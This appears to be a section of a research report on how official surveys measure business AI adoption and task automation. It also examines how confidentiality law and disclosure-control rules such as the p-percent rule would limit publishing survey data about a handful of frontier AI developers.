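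The wording leaves much unexplained, though. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. Bick and colleagues used that ratio to estimate that 34 percent of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Bureau asked the broader question that November, only 17 percent said yes. The estimate assumes that the same ratio holds for American firms, which nobody has tested. If production use is relatively more common among American firms that use AI, 34 percent is too high.

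According to the paper, the remaining differences between the questionnaires are a more likely cause of the gap. A list of eight technologies reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, and the Bureau itself found more AI use when it asked about 18 specific technologies in a supplement in the winter of 2023–24 than it did with its general question. Eurostat's question has no two-week limit. It is also meant for an information technology manager or, in a small firm, the owner, and the instructions rule out anyone who is responsible only for accounting. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but that explains little of the gap, which hardly changes when those firms are removed from the American data too.

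The gap remains in more recent figures. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Germany's federal statistical office, Destatis, reports that 37 percent of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau found the same rate in the spring among American firms with at least 250 employees. Yet Germany was among the countries where workers reported using AI least. It seems more likely that the two official questions still measure different things than that German firms and German workers are behaving very differently.

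### One continent, many rates

Eurostat's figure for the share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 19.95 percent in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). A small part of that increase may come from a change in the question. In 2025 Eurostat added generating pictures, video or sound to its list of AI uses, so a firm that used only an image generator counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user a year later. Bick and colleagues note that this was the second most common category in 2025 but doubt that it was nearly as common a year before, when the tools were much worse. If they are right, most of the increase reflects real growth in AI use.

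Other European surveys have worded the question differently. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study that let about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries report how much they used AI. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) covers a European Commission poll that asked small and medium-sized firms about AI together with "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign tasks, set schedules or judge performance.

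| Survey | What counted as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | AI in production or service processes | 4% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Any of eight listed technologies, for any purpose | 20% |
| European Commission poll, 2026 | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
| European Central Bank, 2025 | Any level of AI use | about 70% |
| European Central Bank, 2025 | AI use that the firm calls significant | 7% |

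The samples and dates differ, so wording does not explain the whole spread. But the last two rows come from the same euro area firms, and AI is either nearly everywhere or still rare among them, depending on whether one counts all use or only significant use.

The order of questions can matter as well. Bick and colleagues discuss a survey of senior executives that found 65 percent of German firms used AI, compared with 26 percent in Eurostat's survey, although the two surveys listed similar technologies. The executives answered a question about their own use of AI before the one about their firm's. An executive who has just reported asking a chatbot for help with a speech may be more likely to say that the firm uses AI. Large firms were also overrepresented, at least in the American part of the sample, so question order is only one possible explanation for the gap.

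In its 2023 Management and Expectations Survey, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in general terms whether they used AI technologies, without listing Eurostat's eight categories, so its results are not directly comparable with Eurostat's.

Even a single questionnaire can produce two rates of AI use. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function and 23 percent had employees who used AI in their work. Some firms reported use by their workers but not by the business, and some reported the reverse.

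*AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys* (Ek and Montagnier, 2021) reviewed the official questions about AI used by seven countries and two international organisations, and found that they covered similar topics in slightly different ways. The review was written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that develops common standards for statistics. In 2019 the OECD had adopted a definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition was meant for policy, and no official definition existed for statistics.

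Questions about AI are hard to word partly because firms often get AI built into products such as search engines, phones or robots, and may not know it is there. In 2020 Eurostat judged the available definitions too complicated for respondents, so it placed its AI questions among those on big data and robotics and planned a separate set for the following year. Ek and Montagnier called for agreed definitions and a shared collection of well-tested questions, and warned that any definition might need to change as AI use changed. Five years later, the St. Louis Fed economists were still hoping that the American and European questions would converge.

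### The dispute over the new question

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued for nearly a year that the official American rate was far too low. Ramp's own index, which uses its customers' purchase records to measure the share of businesses that pay for AI products, stood at 46.6 percent for December 2025. Kharazian objected that the Bureau's old question used an economists' term, "goods and services," that a software company might not know how to apply to itself. He also said the question covered only production, so it missed the finance, sales and customer service departments where much of the automation was taking place.

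He was right about the level, as the Bureau's own interviews confirmed. His claim that the official rate "refused to budge" was less fair, since by Goldschlag's figures the rate more than doubled, from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. A question that misses many users can still track growth, as long as it misses about the same share each time.

A Census Bureau economist who had worked on the survey, and whom Ramp does not name, opposed changing the question's wording. The economist told Kharazian that new wording meant starting over and losing the ability to track the rise in adoption since 2023. Kharazian accepted that loss and supported the change anyway. He also anticipated the objection that the new question picks up weaker uses of AI, and replied that a huge share of American work happens in the back office.

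Both had a point, because they wanted the figure for different purposes. Measuring how many American firms use AI today requires the new question, while finding out whether adoption sped up after a particular model came out requires asking the same question over a long period, even if that question is flawed. The Bureau could have served both purposes by asking the two questions side by side for a few months, though this would have made the form slightly longer.

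Ramp's index may be too high for the country as a whole, because Ramp's customers chose to buy software for managing their spending, and businesses like that may well be quicker than others to buy AI. The index also counts a subscription that nobody uses as adoption. But payment records miss AI that a firm does not pay for separately. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with their office software. Its index puts Google at 4.3 percent of businesses and OpenAI at 36.8 percent. The records would also miss employees who use free chatbots or their own accounts, and companies that run free models on their own computers.

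Payment records are least reliable for measuring AI use at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's engineers do not need to buy a subscription to Claude, so an index of purchases would count Anthropic as an AI user only if the company bought AI from a competitor.

### A question that developers always answer the same way

If the rewording accounts for six or seven percentage points of the jump, it added close to 400,000 firms to the estimated number of American AI users. Very probably no frontier developer was among them, since each would have answered yes under either wording.

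For frontier AI companies, the old question was ambiguous as well as insensitive. It did not distinguish between AI as the product and AI as a tool for making the product, and AI research automation concerns only the second. Machine learning was the first example on the Bureau's list, and a company that trains and sells models necessarily uses machine learning to produce its service. Anthropic could therefore have answered yes in September 2023 even if no one on its staff had ever asked a model for help.

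Finland's figures illustrate what happens as an industry nears full adoption. According to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), the national rate rose by 17 points in a year. In the category for publishing, content production and information technology services, 96 percent of firms already used AI. The national rate can keep rising for years, but the rate in that category can rise by only four more points, however much more its firms come to rely on AI.

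Better wording of the same kind would not help much. Eurostat's question about purposes is more relevant because it includes research and development, but every frontier developer would tick that box year after year. They would also all be at the top of a scale like the European Central Bank's. A developer's staff might well have called their use of AI significant in 2024, when models were helping them write code, and would have to use the same word now that models write most of it. Answers have more room to change when questions cover which functions and tasks AI performs. The same is true of companies' surveys of their own staff, although those surveys have wording problems of their own.

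Even if a question leaves room for change, the answers would eventually reach a ceiling or the question would go out of date, and at the pace of AI development this could happen quickly. The agency would then have to reword the question and break the series. The Census Bureau could have measured the effect of its new wording by giving it to a random half of a panel of 200,000 businesses. Five developers are too few to split this way, so an agency would have to ask all five both the old and new questions for several rounds before dropping the old one.

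## Official measures of how much work AI does

Besides asking whether a firm uses AI, some official surveys ask which parts of the business use it, whether it has taken over tasks from employees, and whether the firm has gained or lost staff as a result. The most detailed recent American example is a supplement that the Census Bureau added to BTOS from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026.

### The BTOS supplement

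The form for this supplement, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), takes about 20 minutes to complete and covers AI use at three levels. Respondents answer the usual question about the firm as a whole and mark, from a list of 15 business functions that includes research and development, those in which the firm used AI in the past six months. They also report whether staff used generative AI for their work and, if so, select the kinds of task from a list that includes writing documents, analysing data and coding.

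Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 65 percent reported three or fewer kinds of task, and 85 percent reported writing or editing. Coding, the main use inside frontier developers, was much less common, at 13 percent according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's summary of the same data, *AI and Employment* (2026).

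Firms could also report that AI had performed a task an employee used to do, enhanced a task an employee still does, or introduced a task nobody had done before, and they could choose more than one answer. The published results appear to conflict. Bonney and colleagues report that 91 percent of firms used AI to enhance employees' tasks, including 66 percent that used it only for that purpose. Tabarrok reports that only 44 percent of AI-using firms enhanced tasks, while 10 percent replaced them and 11 percent added new ones.

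The most likely explanation is that the Census economists left out firms that ticked "none of the above". If so, about 48 percent of AI-using firms reported any effect on tasks, since 44 is 91 percent of 48. The rest said they used AI but that it had not done, improved or added any tasks. Some may have used it very lightly. Others may have ticked "none of the above" because they did not know and the question had no "do not know" option.

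The supplement asked firms that had replaced tasks whether the number was small, moderate or large. An earlier supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, included the same question, so the answers can be compared.

| Answers from AI-using firms | Dec 2023 to Feb 2024 | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increased total employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI decreased total employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change in employment | 94.6% | 95.7% |
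| *Of firms where AI replaced tasks:* | | |
| A small number of tasks | about 85% | 71% |
| A moderate number | 13% | 22% |
| A large number | 2.4% | 7.1% |

The last row is BTOS's closest measure of heavy automation, and its value roughly tripled in two years, but it describes very few firms. If 18 percent of firms use AI, a tenth of those have replaced tasks with it, and 7.1 percent of that tenth have replaced a large number, then about 0.13 percent of American firms, or roughly 7,000, have replaced a large number of tasks with AI. That is perhaps 150 of the supplement's 117,000 respondents.

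Another comparison between the two supplements is less reliable. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 27 percent of AI-using firms in the first supplement had replaced worker tasks. Tabarrok's figure for the second is 10 percent. Firms are unlikely to have handed tasks back to people on that scale. The first supplement had a separate yes-or-no question about replacement, while the second had a list of boxes to tick, and people often skip boxes that apply to them. There were also many more AI users by the second supplement, partly because the question about AI use had been broadened, and many of the new ones probably use AI less.

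### What the headcount answers mean

Tabarrok considers the employment answers unusually direct evidence that AI has not yet changed total employment at the great majority of firms that use it. He adds that weighting firms by their number of employees gives essentially the same result. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent findings from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

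But the question doesn't measure the size of a change in employment, so a firm that shed one post counts the same as one that shed a thousand. Respondents also have to judge how many people the firm would have employed without AI, and someone in the accounts office may overlook vacancies that managers decided not to fill. Deeper use of AI may matter more. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report a decrease in employment if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations to use it. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, use by individual workers made no significant difference. These findings are only correlations, and firms planning to cut staff may be more likely to invest in AI.

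The Census Bureau plans to repeat the AI supplement to its business survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). It also plans to move the questions on generative AI and total employment into the regular survey and add one about AI's effect on new employees. The next supplement will cover more AI users, since the national adoption rate had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Comparisons with the last supplement may be harder because the form has called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

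### Automation in the Annual Business Survey

The Bureau had asked firms about automation before language models became widely used. The 2019 Annual Business Survey covered AI, robotics, specialised software, dedicated equipment and cloud computing from 2016 to 2018. Firms rated their use of each technology as low, moderate or high, or said that they had only tested it or did not use it. Users reported whether the technology had changed the skills they needed or their number of workers, with separate questions for groups such as production and supervisory staff. They also gave their reasons for adopting it, such as automating tasks, replacing outdated processes, improving quality or offering new products.

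*Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.2 percent of firms used AI, though they employed 12.6 percent of workers. Among those firms, 54 percent used it to automate tasks. Most reported no change in employment, about 15 percent reported an increase and fewer than 10 percent a decrease. More than 40 percent said that AI had raised their demand for skills.

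These figures are out of date. Census economists finished analysing them shortly before the first widely used language models came out, so "AI" here mostly means older tools such as machine vision and voice recognition.

The Bureau repeated many of the questions in 2023, for the years 2020 to 2022. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that firms still most often saw no change in their number of workers, whatever technology they adopted. When AI did change the number, it more often increased it. The most common reason for adopting AI was now to improve the quality or reliability of processes, at 45.8 percent, so the share citing task automation must have been lower than that, down from 54 percent in the earlier round. For robots, automating tasks was still a leading reason, at 50.8 percent. Even this round covers a period that ended only weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

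The 2019 survey is the only one in which the Bureau asked the full set of questions of both firms that produce these technologies and firms that use them. About 0.5 percent of firms sold AI, and they employed 2.2 percent of workers. The Bureau dropped the questions for producers in 2023. Its economists looked into measuring adoption indirectly by asking AI producers how many businesses used their products and how widely, but the Bureau judged this infeasible, partly because the answers would be hard to protect.

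A less well-known survey came closer to measuring AI's share of the work. The 2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which covers about 30,000 factories, asked managers whether they used AI for none, up to 50 percent, more than 50 percent or nearly all of each of six functions, including quality control and equipment maintenance. The categories are broad, and a manager would have to guess what half of quality control means. But the answers can keep changing long after a factory starts using AI. The Bureau asked these questions only about manufacturing.

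The Annual Business Survey could carry a similar question. According to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the survey's topics can rotate from year to year, and since May 2026 it has included the government's survey of business research, which used to be separate. The same compulsory form now goes to companies that do research and can include questions about technology.

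### What workers report

Workers can also report their own use of AI. The main American source is the Real-Time Population Survey. Economists outside the statistical agencies run it, so it is not an official statistic. Every quarter since August 2024, they have asked a sample of the population about using generative AI at work and outside it. Allen reports that 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. About 35 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day.

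Only a minority still use AI daily, and they seem to spend little time on it. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives the same month, the largest group, 35 percent, used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29 percent used it for one to five hours. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

Workers report more AI use than the firms surveyed by the Census Bureau do. This is partly because a random sample of workers includes many people from large firms, where AI is more common. But when firms are weighted by employment, the firm rate should be higher than the worker rate. If one firm has 60 employees, half of whom use AI, and another has 40, none of whom do, then 30 percent of workers use AI but 60 percent work at a firm that uses it. If firms knew about all their employees' AI use, the second figure could never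 be lower than the first.

In the BTOS supplement, firms that used AI in a business function employed 32 percent of workers, while about 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used AI themselves. The supplement's question about employees' own tasks produced 41 percent on the same employment-weighted basis, but that matches the worker figure only if everybody at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The surveys cover somewhat different populations, and people who answer surveys about themselves may use AI more than average. Still, the most likely explanation for the gap is that many people who fill in the BTOS form do not know that their colleagues use AI, or do not think it counts. Allen doubts this explanation, partly because executives report high rates of AI use, but most BTOS forms probably go to somebody other than an executive.

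### O\*NET and its fifteen tasks

Economists who want to know how much of a job AI could do usually start from O\*NET, a US government catalogue that lists the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations. They rate how well AI can do each task, then combine the ratings with employment figures to estimate, for example, what share of workers AI might affect.

O\*NET has no entry for people who build frontier models. The nearest is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that almost everything an AI engineer does involves computer software. A researcher who fixed code by hand in 2022 and one who supervises a team of AI agents in 2026 would both say they perform this task.

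Any measure built on only 15 tasks is crude. If researchers marked each task as automated or not, the automated share could move only in steps of one-fifteenth, or 6.7 percentage points. If people were still involved in every task, the share could stay at zero while AI took over most of the coding, and then jump. Epoch AI, a private research group, has proposed a much finer list of tasks for AI research, but it is not an official classification.

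O\*NET also describes what people do. Once AI has taken over a task completely, workers will stop reporting it, and O\*NET may eventually drop it from the list. The data would not show whether the task was dropped because of AI or because the job changed for another reason.

### If a developer answered truthfully

If Anthropic's head of research filled in the BTOS supplement with perfect knowledge and honesty, they would report that the company uses AI in research and development and most other business functions. They would also report that AI had replaced a large number of tasks, enhanced others and added new ones, and that employees had used generative AI for coding, data analysis and developing new products.

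Such an answer would be a useful official record that AI was doing work people used to do at the company. If all the developers had completed both supplements, their answers might show roughly when each moved from "a moderate number" to "a large number". But the form could not show whether that work was in research. The question about replaced tasks covers the whole business, so a company that had automated its customer service and a company that had automated its experiments could give identical answers. "A large number" is also the top of the scale, so a developer's answer would stop changing once it reached that level.

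The headcount answer would be the hardest to interpret. A fast-growing developer might say that AI had increased its employment because it sells AI, even if each research team now needed half as many people. That answer would count as evidence that AI creates jobs, which may be true of the company but reveals little about its research.

Worker surveys would not fill the gap. If the five developers had 50,000 employees between them, a national survey of 5,000 workers would include one or two. Surveying only their staff would solve that problem, but answers to the usual questions about how often they use AI would soon reach a ceiling too. Asking about hours would not be much better, because a researcher can give an AI agent instructions in five minutes and leave it to work all night. Time spent using AI could therefore fall while AI's share of the work rose.

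The factory survey's question would be more informative than any of these if the Bureau asked it of frontier developers, with stages of research in place of quality control and maintenance. If a developer's answer for running experiments moved from "up to 50 percent" to "nearly all", that would be important evidence about AI research automation, but it would not show whether the research was going any faster.

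## Confidentiality rules when there are only a few firms

Even if all five frontier developers told a statistical agency how much of their research is done by AI, the agency might be unable to publish the result, because a reader can sometimes work out one company's answer by subtracting the others from the total. Agencies promise to keep answers confidential, and breaking that promise is usually a crime. The promise also limits how officials may use an answer within government, so an agency that found something alarming at a developer might have to keep it from the officials responsible for AI safety.

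### Who may see an answer

The Census Bureau conducts its surveys under Title 13 of the U.S. Code. Section 9 bars officials from using a firm's answers for anything except statistics, and from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the data a particular firm supplied. Only sworn staff may look at individual replies, though the Bureau can swear in outsiders as temporary employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). Anyone who wrongfully discloses an answer faces up to five years in prison.

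The protection also covers copies of census forms that a firm keeps. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demand the copies that a paper company, St. Regis, had kept. Congress changed the law the following year. Other parts of government can no longer demand such copies, and nobody can use them as evidence without the firm's consent. The law doesn't protect the records used to fill in the form, so if an OpenAI employee filled one in from internal logs, a court could still order the company to hand over the logs, though not its copy of the form.

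U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002), known as CIPSEA, applies to any federal agency that collects answers purely for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. It bars any regulatory, law enforcement or other use that affects the rights or benefits of an identifiable respondent, as well as release under the Freedom of Information Act. The current version is in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. An employee or contractor who knowingly discloses an answer can go to prison for five years and be fined $250,000.

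Congress also gave its reason there, finding that statistics become less accurate and less complete when people trust the pledge less. This is the usual argument for using answers only for statistical purposes, because a firm that expects the tax office or a regulator to read its form has a reason to slant its answers or not reply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) applies the same principle to Eurostat and the national statistical offices. Staff may use confidential data only for statistics unless the firm has clearly agreed to another use, and this duty continues after they leave. The regulation leaves most penalties to the member states. To decide whether a firm is identifiable, officials must consider all the means an outsider might reasonably use, which for a frontier developer would include a good deal of press coverage.

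In 2024 the European Union amended its statistics regulation to let statistical offices require private companies to hand over data they already hold, if the data are strictly necessary for European statistics and the offices cannot get them another way. A company that refuses a binding request from Eurostat faces a fine of at most €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat within three years, which are small sums for a frontier developer. The offices must protect trade secrets and cannot share the data outside the statistical system unless the company agrees.

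British law is looser. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* protects any information that identifies a company, alone or combined with other published information, and disclosing it can bring up to two years in prison. But officials may disclose a firm's answer under a court order or for a criminal investigation. The *Statistics of Trade Act 1947*, the basis for compulsory business surveys, allows wider sharing. A minister whose department holds firms' returns can pass them to another department for use in any of its functions. A later amendment also lets environmental regulators receive the returns for limited purposes.

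### How an agency checks a total

The laws forbid identifying a firm but include no test for whether a table does so. Agencies have developed their own tests, mostly for totals such as sales or research spending. These tests and the remedies for tables that fail them make up disclosure control.

The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors. A total that covers only one firm reveals that firm's answer. If it covers two, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Agencies therefore normally require at least three, according to Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a guide for European statistical offices. They also warn agencies to combine the branches of one company before counting, so Google DeepMind and the rest of Alphabet would be one contributor. A total covering five developers would pass this test.

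A total can include enough firms to pass a minimum-count rule and still reveal one firm's sales. If a company has 99 percent of the sales in a category and fifty tiny competitors share the rest, the total is a very good estimate of that company's sales. Under the dominance rule, an agency withholds a total when the largest n firms contribute more than k percent of it. With n = 1 and k = 90, it withholds any total in which one firm has more than 90 percent.

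Hundepool and colleagues show how a rule that checks only the largest firm's share can fail. Suppose the total is 100,000 and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest has only half, so the total passes. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent above the true figure.

The p-percent rule is built around that calculation. Let x1 and x2 be the largest and second-largest values. The agency withholds the total if

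total − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The left side is the combined contribution of all firms except the two largest. If the second-largest firm subtracts its own figure from the total and treats the remainder as the largest firm's, its estimate is too high by this amount. The rule requires that error to be at least p percent of the largest firm's true figure. Only the second-largest firm's estimate needs checking, because no other single firm can estimate a competitor's figure as closely.

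Here are two invented sets of figures for what five developers spend on computing for research, in billions of dollars, with p = 15.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The five values | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 60, 35, 3, 1, 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Left after removing the two largest | 20 | 5 |
| 15 percent of the largest | 7.5 | 9 |
| Second-largest firm's estimate of the largest | 70, or 40% too high | 65, or 8% too high |
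| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

Both totals are 100 and come from five firms. In case A, the three smaller developers contribute 20, more than the 7.5 needed to protect the largest firm's figure. In case B, they contribute only 5, less than the 9 needed, so the agency cannot publish the total.

An agency could instead use a dominance rule, which withholds a total if the two largest firms together account for more than a set share of it. The share equivalent to p = 15 is about 87 percent, and it gives the same decisions here, since the two firms have 80 percent of the total in case A and 95 percent in case B. Hundepool and colleagues still prefer the p-percent rule because the dominance rule also withholds some safe totals. In one of their examples, the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest firm's value is 15.4 percent too high, which is safe at p = 10, but the equivalent dominance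 rule would block publication.

Agencies have to keep p secret. In case A, the firm that spent 30 can work out that its rival spent at most 70. If it also knew that the total had passed the test at p = 15, it could lower that limit to about 61, because the agency would have withheld the total if the rival had spent more.

### What rivals already know

The ordinary p-percent rule assumes that the second-largest firm has no inside knowledge about the smaller ones. This is reasonable in many industries but doubtful for frontier developers, whose finances and staffing attract a lot of attention and whose researchers often move between them.

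A stricter version of the test allows for this. Suppose the second-largest firm in case A can already estimate what each of the three smaller firms spent to within 30 percent. Those three spent 20 in total, so its estimate of the largest firm's 50 is off by at most 6, or 12 percent. That is less than 15 percent, so the total passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one.

An outsider who knows several firms' figures is an even bigger problem. An investor or supplier that knew what the second, third and fourth developers in case A had spent could subtract their combined 46 from the total of 100 and estimate the largest at 54, only 8 percent too high. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, so this kind of knowledge is possible even among developers. Hundepool and colleagues doubt that agencies can guard against all such knowledge, since an agency usually can't tell who knows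 what. They describe a category of 100 firms, 99 of which are publicly listed and publish their figures. Anyone could subtract those figures from the total to find the last firm's, but they question whether an agency should treat every total from fewer than 101 firms as unsafe.

With five firms, an agency could take the possibility more seriously, because it could check who invests in whom and which figures each company already publishes. It would probably withhold more.

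Sampling also protects firms in ordinary surveys, but it would not protect them in a survey of all five developers. In BTOS, outsiders don't know which firms are in the sample, and each reply represents hundreds of other firms, so a rival can't find another firm's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If an agency surveys all five developers and they all reply, the total is exact and everyone knows whose figures are in it.

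### Withholding, blurring and adding noise

Withholding one figure is often not enough to keep it confidential. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of an industry with three branches and total production of €56,600 million. The agency withholds the figure for the smallest branch but publishes the other two, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Anyone can subtract both from the total and get €998 million. The agency must therefore also withhold a second branch's figure, a step called secondary suppression. If it withholds the €8,002 million figure, readers can work out only that the two hidden branches add up to €9,000 million.

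A new category for frontier developers would affect the figures around it. If the Census Bureau withheld only that category's spending and published the rest, including the total for the software industry, readers could find the missing number by subtraction. The Bureau would have to withhold the figure for another part of the industry too, perhaps one that other people rely on.

An agency might also add noise by multiplying each firm's figure by a random factor slightly above or below 1 before adding them up. In case B, suppose the factors are 1.12, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1. The published total becomes 104, and the second-largest firm's estimate of its rival rises from 65 to 69, which is 15 percent too high. Other factors could make the estimate more accurate, but the firm would have no way of knowing. The random changes mostly cancel out across thousands of firms but not across five, so the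 published total could rise or fall by several percent even if the firms' actual figures hadn't changed.

The Census Bureau can no longer use this method in its own publications, because the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has banned noise there and at the Bureau of Economic Analysis since 4 June 2026. The order tells both agencies to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau explained in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, and acknowledged that the permitted methods could reduce the amount of detail it publishes. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) objects that the order leaves the agencies with only the two oldest and crudest methods of protection.

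For a survey of five developers, the preference for coarsening probably matters more than losing the option to add noise. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on withholding figures, so it would usually have published nothing in case B. Under the order, staff would first have to consider whether they could publish a range.

### Two failures the p-percent rule misses

The p-percent rule applies only to amounts and tests each total separately, so a table can pass it and still reveal a firm's answer.

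Suppose an agency asks the five developers whether AI systems run experiments without a person approving each one, and publishes that all five said yes. Every reader would then know each developer's answer. A rule that checks whether one firm dominates a total would not prevent this, because yes-or-no answers have no amounts to compare. Publishing that none of the five said yes would reveal just as much. If four said yes, the public would not know which four, but the developer that said no would know that all its rivals had said yes.

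A standard check might let an agency publish a unanimous answer from five known companies. American agencies generally do not treat counts of businesses as sensitive, according to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of a government working paper on disclosure control. This makes sense for a count of bakeries in Ohio. But the law bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a firm's data, and a unanimous answer reveals what each of the five companies said.

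The other failure comes from comparing two tables. Suppose the agency publishes the total of 100 from case A, which passes. Then a sixth developer that spent 12 joins the survey, and the new total is 112. The new total also passes, because the four smaller firms now contribute 32 against a threshold of 7.5. If the other five spent about the same as before, anyone can subtract 100 from 112 and learn roughly what the newcomer spent.

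When a sixth developer joins a survey of five, the other firms' figures will usually have changed too, which gives the newcomer some cover. But when the group of firms behind a series changes, good statistical practice is to publish one period's figure on both the old and the new basis, to show the size of the series break. Those two figures would give the newcomer's answer exactly. A merger or a company that drops out of the survey creates the same problem. Statisticians call tables that share figures "linked tables", and *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's statistics office, covers them. An agency surveying frontier developers would have to check every new figure against everything it had already published about them.

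The rule is also poorly suited to the figures that matter most for AI research automation. It was designed for sums in which some firms are far larger than others, but speed-ups are ratios, and every developer's might lie between 1 and 3. If four developers reported 1.5 and the fifth reported 3, the total of 9 would easily pass, with 4.5 left over against a threshold of 0.45. But a developer that reported 1.5, and believed that three of its rivals were in about the same position, could work out that the last one was far ahead, which may be what that company most wanted to hide.

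### Ways to publish something anyway

An agency facing a total like case B has several options besides withholding it, though the laws treat them differently.

| Option | Census Bureau (Title 13) | US agency bound only by CIPSEA | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an identifiable figure with the firm's consent | No exception in section 9 | Yes, if the agency's head approves | Yes | Yes, in writing for compulsory surveys |
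| Publish a range or an index | Yes, if it identifies no firm's data | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |
| Publish after a long delay | Allowed, but the same test applies | Same | Same | Same |
| Let researchers see the raw answers | Yes, as sworn staff | Yes, as agents of the agency | Yes, without names | Yes, once approved |

The most direct route to publication is consent. The agency does not always need it from all five firms, but the largest firm's consent may not be enough. In case B, if the company that spent 60 agrees, the agency must next protect the company that spent 35. The largest firm could subtract its own 60 from the total and estimate its rival's spending at 40, about 14 percent too high, so the total still fails at p = 15. If both companies agree, the agency must next protect the one that spent 3. The others' spending easily hides that figure, so the agency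 can publish.

The American agency that produces farm statistics has used such agreements. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reports that, for the agency's regular estimates, every firm whose data could be revealed must agree, the agreements come up for renewal every five years, and a firm can withdraw. If a series about frontier developers used the same terms, one company's withdrawal could end it, perhaps at a time when the figures were of particular interest.

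The Census Bureau may be unable to publish a firm's identifiable data even with the firm's consent. CIPSEA allows identifiable disclosure with consent only if no other law prohibits it, and section 9 of Title 13 prohibits identifiable publication, with no exception for firms that agree. But section 8 lets a firm obtain a copy of its own report, so a developer could publish its figures without any change in the law. This would make it easier to work out what other developers had reported, because readers could subtract the disclosed figures from any published total.

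An agency can publish **ranges** without anyone's permission. In case B, it could report that spending was between 75 and 125. The second-largest firm would learn only that its four rivals had together spent between 40 and 90, which reveals little about the largest. But total spending could rise by a quarter without leaving the range. That may be acceptable for frontier developers, since people mostly want to know whether AI research is going a little faster or several times faster, and ranges that are each double the last would show that.

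**An index** sets the first year at 100 and shows only growth after that. Rivals can't subtract their own spending from it because they don't know the actual total. But if one year's total leaks, they can work out all the others. An index also reveals a lot when one firm dominates. Suppose the largest developer in case B doubled its spending and the others spent the same as before. The index would rise to 160, and a rival whose spending had not changed would know that the other firms' combined spending had grown by more than 60 percent.

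**Delaying publication** helps mainly by making the figures less valuable to competitors, so firms may be more willing to consent to their release. But none of these confidentiality provisions sets a date after which a firm's answer becomes public, and a firm can still subtract its own figure from an old total to learn about its rivals. Delayed figures would also come too late to serve as a warning.

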